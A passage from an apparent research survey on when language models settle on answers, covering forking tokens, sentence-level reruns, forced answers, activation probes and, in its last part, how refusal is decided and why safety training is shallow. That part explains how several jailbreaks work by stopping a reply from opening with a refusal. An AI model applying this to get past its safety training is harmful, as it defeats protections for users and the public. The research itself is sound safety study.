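The rerun method is simple to check on text, because an experimenter can plant choices at known positions. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to fill in five blanks, choosing between two words for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They cut the completed text at different points and regenerated the rest, using 10,000 generations in total. The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the text first revealed which word the model had picked.

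In ordinary text, nobody knows the positions beforehand. Bigelow and colleagues searched for them in answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven tasks. At every token of an answer, they completed the text 30 times from each alternative token that the model gave at least a 5% probability, and had a second model extract the final answers. This took about a million tokens, or two dollars, per answer, so they limited themselves to about 30 questions per task.

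One question required naming an American actress born on a certain date. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and from then on nearly every completion ended with Mia Sara. In a physics problem, the final answer remained uncertain until the model wrote the first digit of an acceleration, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

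Such forking tokens do not always have an obvious meaning. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add an unnecessary detail.

A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43% of answers to MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), 27% of answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and none of the answers to a simple task about coin flips. In most answers without an abrupt change, the model was confident in one outcome throughout.

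That test covers only the path the model took. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that the model would finish a text without drawing an alternative token that would have sharply shifted the answers. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. For the coin-flip questions it was 20%, even though none of those answers contained an abrupt change. Each such token was unlikely on its own, but the chance of drawing at least one grew over the length of the text.

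The exact figures deserve some caution because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each completion by the probability the model gave it. Likely completions already turn up more often in a sample, so this weighting counts their likelihood twice and lets a few completions dominate an estimate. Some changes may therefore look sharper than they would if every completion counted equally.

According to Li and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, reported the same kind of event in mathematics, where a single token can sharply lower the chance of a correct answer. Developers have used these "pivotal tokens" to give models feedback on individual steps during training.

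Li and colleagues then ran a broader survey on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. They took 400 questions from each, cut every answer at a series of points, and regenerated the rest 100 times per cut. They counted a jump when the probability of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, jumps occurred in 42.2% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Microsoft's Phi-3 and 16.6% from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The text between two cuts can contain many tokens, so a jump does not necessarily come from a single forking token.

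Outputs with jumps were less accurate for every model on every benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a jump, because the probability of an output's own final answer can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5 beforehand. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that reasoning goes wrong at the jumps.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. A correct output starts at a probability of 0.9, so it has no room for a jump unless that probability first falls. A wrong output starts at 0.1 or less and has to rise to 1. Wrong outputs would therefore contain more jumps even if right and wrong answers formed equally suddenly. A fairer test would compare outputs that start from the same probability, or count jumps relative to the room available.

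### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

Long chains of thought have too many tokens to test each one, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten problems from MATH that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They regenerated the rest of the chain 100 times from the start of each sentence, or roughly 30 million tokens per chain if each rerun is as long as the text it replaces.

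A rerun often begins with the same idea in other words, and such a rerun can't show whether the idea mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the reruns whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They measured the original sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the final answers from these reruns and those from reruns that kept the sentence. They call sentences with an outsized effect thought anchors.

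Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had the most effect on the final answer. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but had less effect.

Forcing an answer after each sentence, much as Dalton did with addition, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations changing the answer most. The rankings differ because a calculation often produces a result that earlier sentences had already made nearly inevitable. If the model has written that it will convert a number to decimal, it will almost certainly do so. Reruns show the change when this plan appears, but a forced answer changes only once the conversion is complete.

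One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first gets 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which overlooks a leading zero. The share of reruns that reach the correct answer, 19, falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The conversion takes another 28 sentences. Forcing the model to answer right away does not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model cannot yet give the result.

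Bogdan and colleagues also tried to identify important sentences from the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some parts of the network concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often plans or checks. The attention a sentence received was only weakly correlated with its effect on later sentences in the reruns (rank correlation 0.22). Measuring attention takes much less compute than rerunning generation, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute.

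The filter on meaning has a drawback. If the model writes nearly the same sentence in 95 of 100 reruns, only five remain for the comparison, and those five follow a path the model seldom takes. A sentence that was almost certain to appear can therefore get a high score. Replacing it with a different sentence would affect the outcome, but its appearance resolves little of the uncertainty that the model's sampling creates.

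### Why an unpredictable token is often not a fork

Some training methods use entropy as a shortcut for finding forks. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it can be calculated at each token during ordinary generation with little extra computation. Tokens with high entropy seem a natural place to look because a fork needs at least two plausible continuations.

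*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) shows that the problem with "big" and "large" arises in practice. The model sometimes split its probability between "company" and "company's", which raised the entropy even though the choice didn't affect the conclusion. Completing the text from each word reveals this, because the final answers are alike.

Entropy can also be low at a real fork. Compare two cases:

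- The model chooses between two synonyms with equal probability. The entropy is 1 bit, and the choice resolves none of the uncertainty about the outcome.
- The model picks one token with a probability of 95% and another with 5%. The first leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, but by the variance identity this token resolves about 25% of the remaining uncertainty.

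A search that ranked tokens by entropy would put the synonyms first.

Pang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They tested models on judging whether two figures in financial documents refer to the same fact. For each response, they take the five tokens with the highest entropy, try three likely alternatives to each, and complete the text ten times from every alternative. This requires only 150 completions. A token counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the completions reach a different answer from the original response. In their best model, many of the forks they found were words such as "different" and "not", which bear directly on the judgement. In a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the forks were more often connectives such as "but" and "because".

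The procedure selects candidates by entropy, so it can miss forks like the 95% case. It also doesn't compare the results with reruns that keep the original token, so it can mistake chance variation for a fork when the answer is still open. Suppose 40% of completions would differ from the original answer whichever word comes next. More than half of ten completions will then differ by chance about 17% of the time. With three alternatives, the procedure would count a harmless choice between synonyms as a fork about 42% of the time. Rerunning from the original token as well, as Bogdan and colleagues do with sentences, removes this error.

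### Which models, which outcomes, which positions

All of these text experiments used GPT-3.5 or models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. The most detailed image experiments used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A stronger model might produce fewer forks on the same questions because its answer is more often settled from the start. On harder questions its answer could still be unsettled, and we can't infer from these studies how its forks would be distributed.

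The results also depend on the outcome classes the experimenters chose. Khilar's median image had settled as an animal well before it settled as a horse, so the time at which it committed depends on which class is used. In mathematics, a token that changes the final answer from one wrong answer to another counts as a fork if each answer is its own class, but not if the only classes are right and wrong. Bigelow and colleagues tested stories that had to end with one of two given sentences, and found an abrupt change in only 7% of them. The same stories may have forked over their setting or characters, but those forks would not show up when the classes are the two endings.

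Forks also occur at different points in different tasks. In Bigelow and colleagues' last-letter puzzles, abrupt changes were most common near the beginning, though many also came near the end. In the two mathematics tasks and the questions that required combining several facts, most came in the middle, possibly at individual steps of the reasoning. Many of the changes in the MMLU answers came close to the end, some perhaps when the model first wrote down the result, as in the physics problem.

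## When a reasoning model's answer settles: cutting the reasoning short and reading its activations

Rerunning a chain of thought from every sentence can take tens of millions of tokens, so many studies of reasoning models use one of two methods that need less compute. They either cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once, or train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations. Researchers also use probes to predict refusals, and some look for cheating in answers that settle unusually early, but much of the evidence comes from exam questions and puzzles. The results conflict. In some experiments the answer seems settled before the model has written any reasoning, and in others it seems to settle only in the last few lines.

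### Demanding an answer after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. For each finished chain of thought, they followed four steps:

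1. They split the text into sentences and cut it after each one, as well as before the first.
2. At each cut they closed the reasoning and appended "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model had to answer immediately.
3. They recorded the answer and the probability the model gave to the answer's first token, which they call the step confidence.
4. They found the sentence that raised this confidence the most, and named it the commitment boundary.

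Each forced answer was compared with the model's final answer, whether or not that was correct, so by this measure a model can commit to a wrong answer.

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning and then 0.15, 0.12, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of four sentences. The third sentence is the boundary because it adds 0.73, about 15 times the next largest rise. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the median ratio of the largest rise to the next largest was 4.6 over 3,119 chains. Most confidence values in these chains were close to either the starting level or the final level, so the answer usually became the favourite suddenly.

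The models usually reached the boundary some way into their reasoning. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20b's confidence rose mostly within a short stretch of its reasoning, but that stretch did not come early.

Scalena and colleagues excluded from these figures every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The answers to those questions may have been settled from the start, so the average settling point over all questions could be earlier. They also excluded chains in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This second filter favours large jumps, because confidence rises by at least 0.5 over every remaining chain.

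A third filter dealt with answers that begin with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because confidence in one can look like confidence in the other. This problem affected 51 of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems, so the Gemma result there may be based on few examples.

A model can also give a confident forced answer and later change it. In about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, the model passed the midpoint between its initial and final confidence while giving an answer that it later dropped. These temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69, so high confidence does not reliably show that the model will keep an answer. Separate chains for the same problem tended to share these answers, which suggests that many were tempting mistakes or intermediate results that come from the problem itself.

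In every chain that Scalena and colleagues examined, the confidence stayed above the midpoint after the boundary. We would expect this if the model had committed. But each chain is a single path, and a forced answer cannot show how often other continuations from the same sentence would have reached a different answer.

### Whether the rest of the reasoning matters

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test this, they corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems by raising or lowering randomly chosen numbers by up to 5, then made the model answer.

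| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the errors came before the boundary, the model was given only the damaged text up to that point, but when they came after it, the model was given the whole chain and could recover the answer from the undamaged first part. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text had some influence.

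Dalton's work on addition shows how a passage the model uses can look unnecessary because the same information appears nearby. Blocking the model's attention to the step that applied a carry disrupted its answers little more than blocking a random step did. Dalton also blocked the step just before it, which usually stated the carry. The accuracy of the model trained with reinforcement learning then fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton blocked a random pair of steps.

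Stopping early is a more practical test, since it should not reduce accuracy if the answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the forced answer at each sentence would be the final one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe predicted that it would. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first such signal saved 39% of the reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of the model's accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved just 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Some of these losses occur because the probe fires too soon, so not all of them come from answers that would have changed after the boundary.

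### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, added a comparison with what the text itself reveals. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions with four options. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to predict the final choice in three ways:

- a probe read the activations up to that point;
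- the model itself had to answer immediately;
- a second language model read the partial reasoning and named the option that the first had settled on, or said that it could not tell.

They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer already gives the final choice but the text still reads as though the question were open.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, most of which test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began much closer to chance and improved more gradually.

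To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved. A value near 0 means they improved at about the same rate. For R1, the value fell from 0.417 on MMLU-Redux to 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond, so the mismatch almost disappeared. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell only by about half, from 0.435 to 0.227.

The result for easy questions fits the variance identity, since little is left for the reasoning to determine when the prompt nearly fixes the answer. The monitor is also bound to lag on these questions, because it could abstain until the text pointed to an option, even when the answer was obvious.

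In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe gave R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

But on another question, about Python 3, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2 rose to 90%. Then the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Occasional reversals like this are expected, because Boppana and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated, and a calibrated 90% prediction is wrong one time in ten. Calibration makes these probes more informative than a high AUROC alone would. Among states where a calibrated probe gives an answer a probability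 of 90%, the average outcome probability for that answer is also 90%.

Expressions of doubt are a weaker guide. Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were less than half as common in the 215 confident responses as in the others (0.020 against 0.045 per step). Within chains, Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. A response with frequent expressions of doubt is therefore more likely to concern an open question, but a single "wait" does not show that the answer is still open at that point.

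Boppana and colleagues also repeated the MMLU-Redux test on smaller models derived from R1. The larger the model, the better a probe could predict its answer at the beginning of the reasoning. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance. A larger model may simply recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out, so a result about when answers settle on a given exam may not carry over to more capable models.

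### Answers that a probe can read before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations at the last token of the prompt. They gave yes-or-no questions to five chatbots with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and asked them to think step by step. To build their probe, they averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it answered "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new activation points along that direction, the more likely a "yes" is.

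The probe worked best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 | 0.748 |

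Because the models drew their tokens at random, an AUROC of 0.996 means that few answers were still open at the prompt.

The lower score for logical deduction is harder to interpret, because either the answers were not yet settled or the probe failed to detect them. Individual models also depart from the pattern in the table. On this task, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 points and left Gemma 2 2B's unchanged, yet the probe predicted the larger model's answers better (0.878 against 0.688). An answer can be hard to predict because the model works it out while reasoning, or because the model is close to guessing.

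Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token of the reasoning. This often flipped correct answers, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to the probe's. The random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing would on a yes-or-no question. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes flipped fewer answers. In a separate test on a reasoning model, both kinds of push rarely changed the answer.

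When the push succeeded, the written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model's reasoning justified the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other chains, the premises remained true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

The experiment shows that this direction influences the answer, but because the push continued throughout the reasoning, it does not show that the activations at the prompt had already fixed the answer. Cox and colleagues tested that more simply in two ways. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task at most 20% of answers changed. When they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

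These two results are compatible with each other, because the models would seldom have written the inserted mistake themselves.

### Tasks on which the answer settles late

Commitment came late on Dalton's addition problems. Dalton took three versions of one model from different stages of training and had each version answer from its own reasoning and from the others'. At most 18.8% of the chains of reasoning were committed to the right answer halfway through, and at most 44.4% were after four-fifths of the reasoning. At the end, the share was between 40.0% and 84.4%, depending on which version wrote the reasoning and which answered.

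Chains that end in a wrong answer never count as committed here, which lowers all of these figures. But in every combination, at least 40% of chains had committed by the end, so more than half of the commitments came in the second half of the reasoning.

Another of Dalton's tests avoids the problem of interrupting the model in the middle of a column. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 99 of 100 problems with two or four digits right when it answered directly, but only 90 when it reasoned first. The ten problems it missed after reasoning were all ones it had answered correctly without reasoning. It could already give the right answer to these at the prompt, and its reasoning led it to a different one.

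Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a choice between acting and abstaining. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. They trained probes to predict that decision at several points:

| Position | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

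A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.63, so the activations added little until the last quarter. The sample had only 196 examples, and the probes covered no positions between 75% and the end. Most of the tests used three-line conversations. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the reasoning began, but it was much weaker than the signal at the end.

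Training can move a decision from the end of the reasoning to the prompt, so the late signal is not a fixed feature of the task. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the prompt predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.997.

Their experiments also show that cutting reasoning short can change a decision by disturbing the format, so a change doesn't prove that the decision was still open. Without any reasoning, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from the disturbed format, which pushed the model towards speaking. The 12.6-point difference between the two conditions is better evidence that the first half of the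 reasoning contributed to the decision.

Searching for a jump in confidence would not have worked here either, because the model gave its chosen action a probability near 1 whether its reasoning was complete, missing or corrupted.

### A probe may be reading the next word

The jump to 0.976 may simply be due to the probe detecting the next word, since the model is about to write its decision at the end of its reasoning. Mendi and Bent themselves warn that a probe in this position can pick up what the reasoning has just stated.

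Han and colleagues built their logic-puzzle experiment around this objection, and their probes identified the wrong candidate about to appear (96.6%) far more often than the final answer (22.1%). They also followed the final-answer probe as the model approached its conclusion:

| Position relative to the answer's first appearance in the conclusion | Final answer identified |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 18.2% |
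| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

The first figure is close to chance level. A lasting record of a decision should not fade within two tokens of the answer appearing, but information used to write the next word could fade that quickly.

A probe might also fail because it is too insensitive. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations. Adding the signal at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect a weak signal of this kind. The model may, however, represent its answer in some other form.

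In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. The information that was easiest to read at those positions strongly affected which name came next but had almost no visible effect on the final answer.

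This objection applies less to some of the other experiments. Forced answers come from the model itself, so no probe can misread them. Cox and colleagues' probes worked just before the model began reasoning, many tokens before the answer. The objection applies most to probes placed near the end of the reasoning.

In the experiment where the final answer was easier to predict, Han and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B. They used one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next option letter to appear in the reasoning, and both could draw on all of the preceding reasoning. At positions where the two letters differed, the final-answer probe beat a guess of the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, and the next-letter probe beat it by 23.0. Even before any letter had appeared in the reasoning, the final-answer probe beat the guess by 40.2 points.

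The probe appears to track the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, it named the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.

Qwen3.5-4B was one of the models that had shown the opposite pattern on the puzzles, but on MMLU it gave the same result at the one layer where all of its probes trained properly. So the reversal does not depend on using a different model. Han and colleagues tried to complete the comparison by using the new type of probe on the puzzles, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably.

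### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model recalls an answer or works it out. MMLU questions often need only recall, and Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer early on them, as could Han and colleagues. The logic puzzles require several steps. Llama-3.1-8B, the second model that Han and colleagues tested on the puzzles, was right 17.8% of the time (chance level) when it answered directly and 51.1% when it reasoned first. If a model has to compute an answer in its written reasoning, a probe can't read that answer from the activations at the prompt.

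Dalton's results limit this explanation. The model could do most of the additions without reasoning, but its answers still did not settle at the prompt. A model that writes out a calculation can make mistakes that it would avoid by answering directly. An answer can therefore be unsettled at the prompt even when the question is easy for the model, though easy questions and settled answers may often go together.

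Scalena and colleagues concluded that model family matters more than difficulty, and their ranges for Gemma and gpt-oss-20b do not overlap. But they excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the largest effect. The same rule would have excluded most of Dalton's addition problems, so the Scalena and Dalton studies describe almost entirely different sets of questions.

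Reporting the boundary as a percentage may also make model families look more different than they are. If two models both reach their answer after 300 tokens, but one stops at 500 and the other keeps checking until 1,500, their boundaries fall at 60% and 20%, even though the models differ only in how long they continue after reaching the answer.

The remaining differences come from what each method measures. A forced answer shows what the model would say if stopped at that point. This is the right measurement for deciding when to stop generation, but it can place commitment too late or too early. In Bogdan and colleagues' base-16 problem, forced answers would have shown the effect of the model's plan late. In Dalton's ten failed additions, forcing an answer at the prompt would have produced the right answer, with no sign of the coming mistake.

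A probe is most informative about commitment when it predicts randomly sampled answers almost perfectly. When it does only moderately well, a comparison with the next word helps show what the probe has found.

Reruns would test the commitment boundary more directly. An experimenter could use forced answers to find the boundary sentence, then have the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the boundary marks commitment, the final answers should vary in the first set and nearly all agree in the second. If they nearly all agree in both sets, the model had committed earlier and the sentence only made the answer available. With only two cut points, the 200 reruns would take at most about 120,000 tokens for a 600-token chain, assuming each is no longer than the text it replaces.

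## Where refusal is decided: chatbots, reasoning models and diffusion language models

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Refusal suits the methods of the previous sections because most replies either help or decline, so a classifier can sort thousands of them. The point at which a model commits to helping or refusing depends on how it generates text. A chatbot that answers directly has to start doing one or the other with its first words. A reasoning model could reason about the request before replying, and a diffusion language model can write a refusal anywhere in its reply and at any generation step.

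### The opening words of a chatbot's reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where safety training changes a model. They compared two base models, which have learned only to continue text, with the chatbots that developers had made from them. The pairs came from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families, each with about 7 billion parameters. The measurement had three steps:

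1. They took 330 harmful instructions and produced a harmful answer to each, using a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused.
2. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model and the chatbot the same instruction and the same text so far, and recorded the probabilities that each gave to the next token.
3. They calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and averaged it over the answers.

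The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chatbot continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its response.

Such a model can still look safe. Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the chatbot does so 99% of the time, but both continue any given opening in the same way. The KL divergence between them is then 3.2 bits at the first token and zero at every later token. Training has changed only how the chatbot begins, yet it refuses almost every time.

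The real models came close to this. The Llama chatbot opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions, and the Gemma chatbot opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. With other refusal openings, between 2.7% and 16.4% of replies were harmful. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline do not then give instructions.

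For chatbots of this generation, these figures support Li and colleagues' assumption that the critical window for jailbreaks is at the first token. Qi and colleagues also trace several known ways of getting past refusal to the same weakness, since each stops the reply from opening in its usual way.

When nobody interfered, the Llama chatbot gave no harmful replies to these instructions, so the probability of refusal was close to 1 from the start. The likely alternatives to "I cannot" were mostly other ways of refusing, and choosing among them made little difference to the outcome. The first token becomes decisive only if something forces one that the model would hardly ever draw. The measurement therefore does not show that a chatbot's first word normally determines whether it refuses. Shallow alignment describes how easily an outside intervention can overturn a refusal. On a borderline request,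 where the model might well begin by either refusing or complying, the first token could be a real forking token.

A newer measurement found a similar concentration in text that the model wrote itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, with a copy that had extra safety instructions in its prompt. Across 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens of the response and faded after about the 30th. It was especially large at words that open a helpful reply, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer, more so than their early position alone would explain.

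Both copies had the same weights, so Fu and colleagues measured where a safety instruction changes the model's predictions, not where safety training had changed them. Together, the two studies suggest that the early concentration of these changes is not limited to one training procedure or to harmful answers written by another model.

Stock openings may be a poorer marker of refusal in newer systems. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. Three older models mostly gave no reason (GPT-4o in 92% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%) and often used stock wording. Most of the newer models gave mainly ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of cases. A refusal that gives a reason may still begin with "I can't", but searching only for stock phrases could miss refusals that begin differently.

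Recognising a harmful request is also different from refusing it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracked signs of both token by token in a medical language model. Signs of safety concern appeared while the model was still reading an unsafe clinical request, but signs of refusal were largely absent until it began to answer. In the six cases where the model complied with a harmful request, the same signs of concern appeared but refusal never formed. Six cases are few, but they show why a probe for harmful requests can't replace a probe for refusal.

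### Why training changes the later tokens so little

Developers usually train on whole refusals, which can run to hundreds of tokens, but the effect of this training stops after the first few. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this is because the base model can already continue a refusal confidently once it has begun, so training has little left to correct.

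A language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of q, a training step pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − q. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a word in the middle a probability of 99%. Training pushes the first word's score up with a strength of 0.95 and the middle word's with a strength of 0.01, which is 95 times weaker.

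Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming that, after some position in the response, the base model gives every next token in the training data a probability above 1 − ε. The argument then runs as follows:

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities.
2. The gradient of the next-token probabilities, which measures how strongly they respond to changes in the model's parameters, is therefore less than C√(2ε). The constant C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the scores.
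3. This suppresses the later tokens' contribution to training, both when developers train on model refusals and when they train on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.
4. The first update therefore leaves the later predictions almost unchanged. The assumption still holds in a slightly weaker form at the second update, and the argument repeats.

For a fixed number of sufficiently small updates, the later predictions stay as close to the base model's as we like.

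The assumption holds only loosely in practice. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption. At ε = 0.5, the bound in step 2 is too loose to rule anything out, and the push on a later token is about half as strong as the push on a first word with a probability of 5%.

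Later tokens therefore receive a training signal, but much of it may concern wording. A refusal can continue in many equivalent ways, and training the model to prefer "request" over "question" does not make it more likely to refuse. This could explain why the pattern appears even though the gradients do not vanish, but Lyu and colleagues did not separate the signal about wording from the signal about whether to refuse.

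Qi and colleagues also point out that training rarely covers harmful answers that are already under way. People who write example replies do not normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise. This fits with the earlier explanation that training adds little to refusals already under way.

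### Predicting refusal before a reasoning model has thought

A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to consider a request before it replies. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models do this: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The study used 2,500 harmful prompts from difficult benchmarks and several thousand harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Four safety classifiers labelled each final reply as a refusal or not.

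They first trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the thinking. It predicted the final outcome with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. A similar classifier given only the word the model had written there did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations, not the choice of word. When Ri and colleagues placed probes throughout the prompt, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

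A probe can score well partly by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues limited this problem by also scoring the two sets separately, which gave the range from 0.84 to 0.95. Pooling the sets raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.97, as we would expect if the pooled test included some easier comparisons. But even within one set, a probe can do well just by recognising which prompts the model usually refuses.

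To see what the thinking adds, they generated eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they sampled eight final replies without further thinking. They scored the disagreement among these replies as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. The score is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and eight coin flips would average 0.875. The average score was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the thinking, and it fell further at later cuts.

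An average near 0.2 could mean that every cut produces about 94% of one outcome and 6% of the other, or that more than three quarters of the cuts are completely settled and the rest are still evenly split. We cannot tell from the average alone whether a minority of prompts stay open much longer.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the thinking. Agreement among forced replies is only indirect evidence for this. If all eight replies refused at the 20% cut and all eight complied at the 60% cut, disagreement would be zero at both cuts even though the outcome had reversed. Their comparison of the models with and without thinking is more direct. They sampled 32 replies per prompt in each condition, and the majority outcome was the same in both for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set.

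### Changes of mind that change nothing

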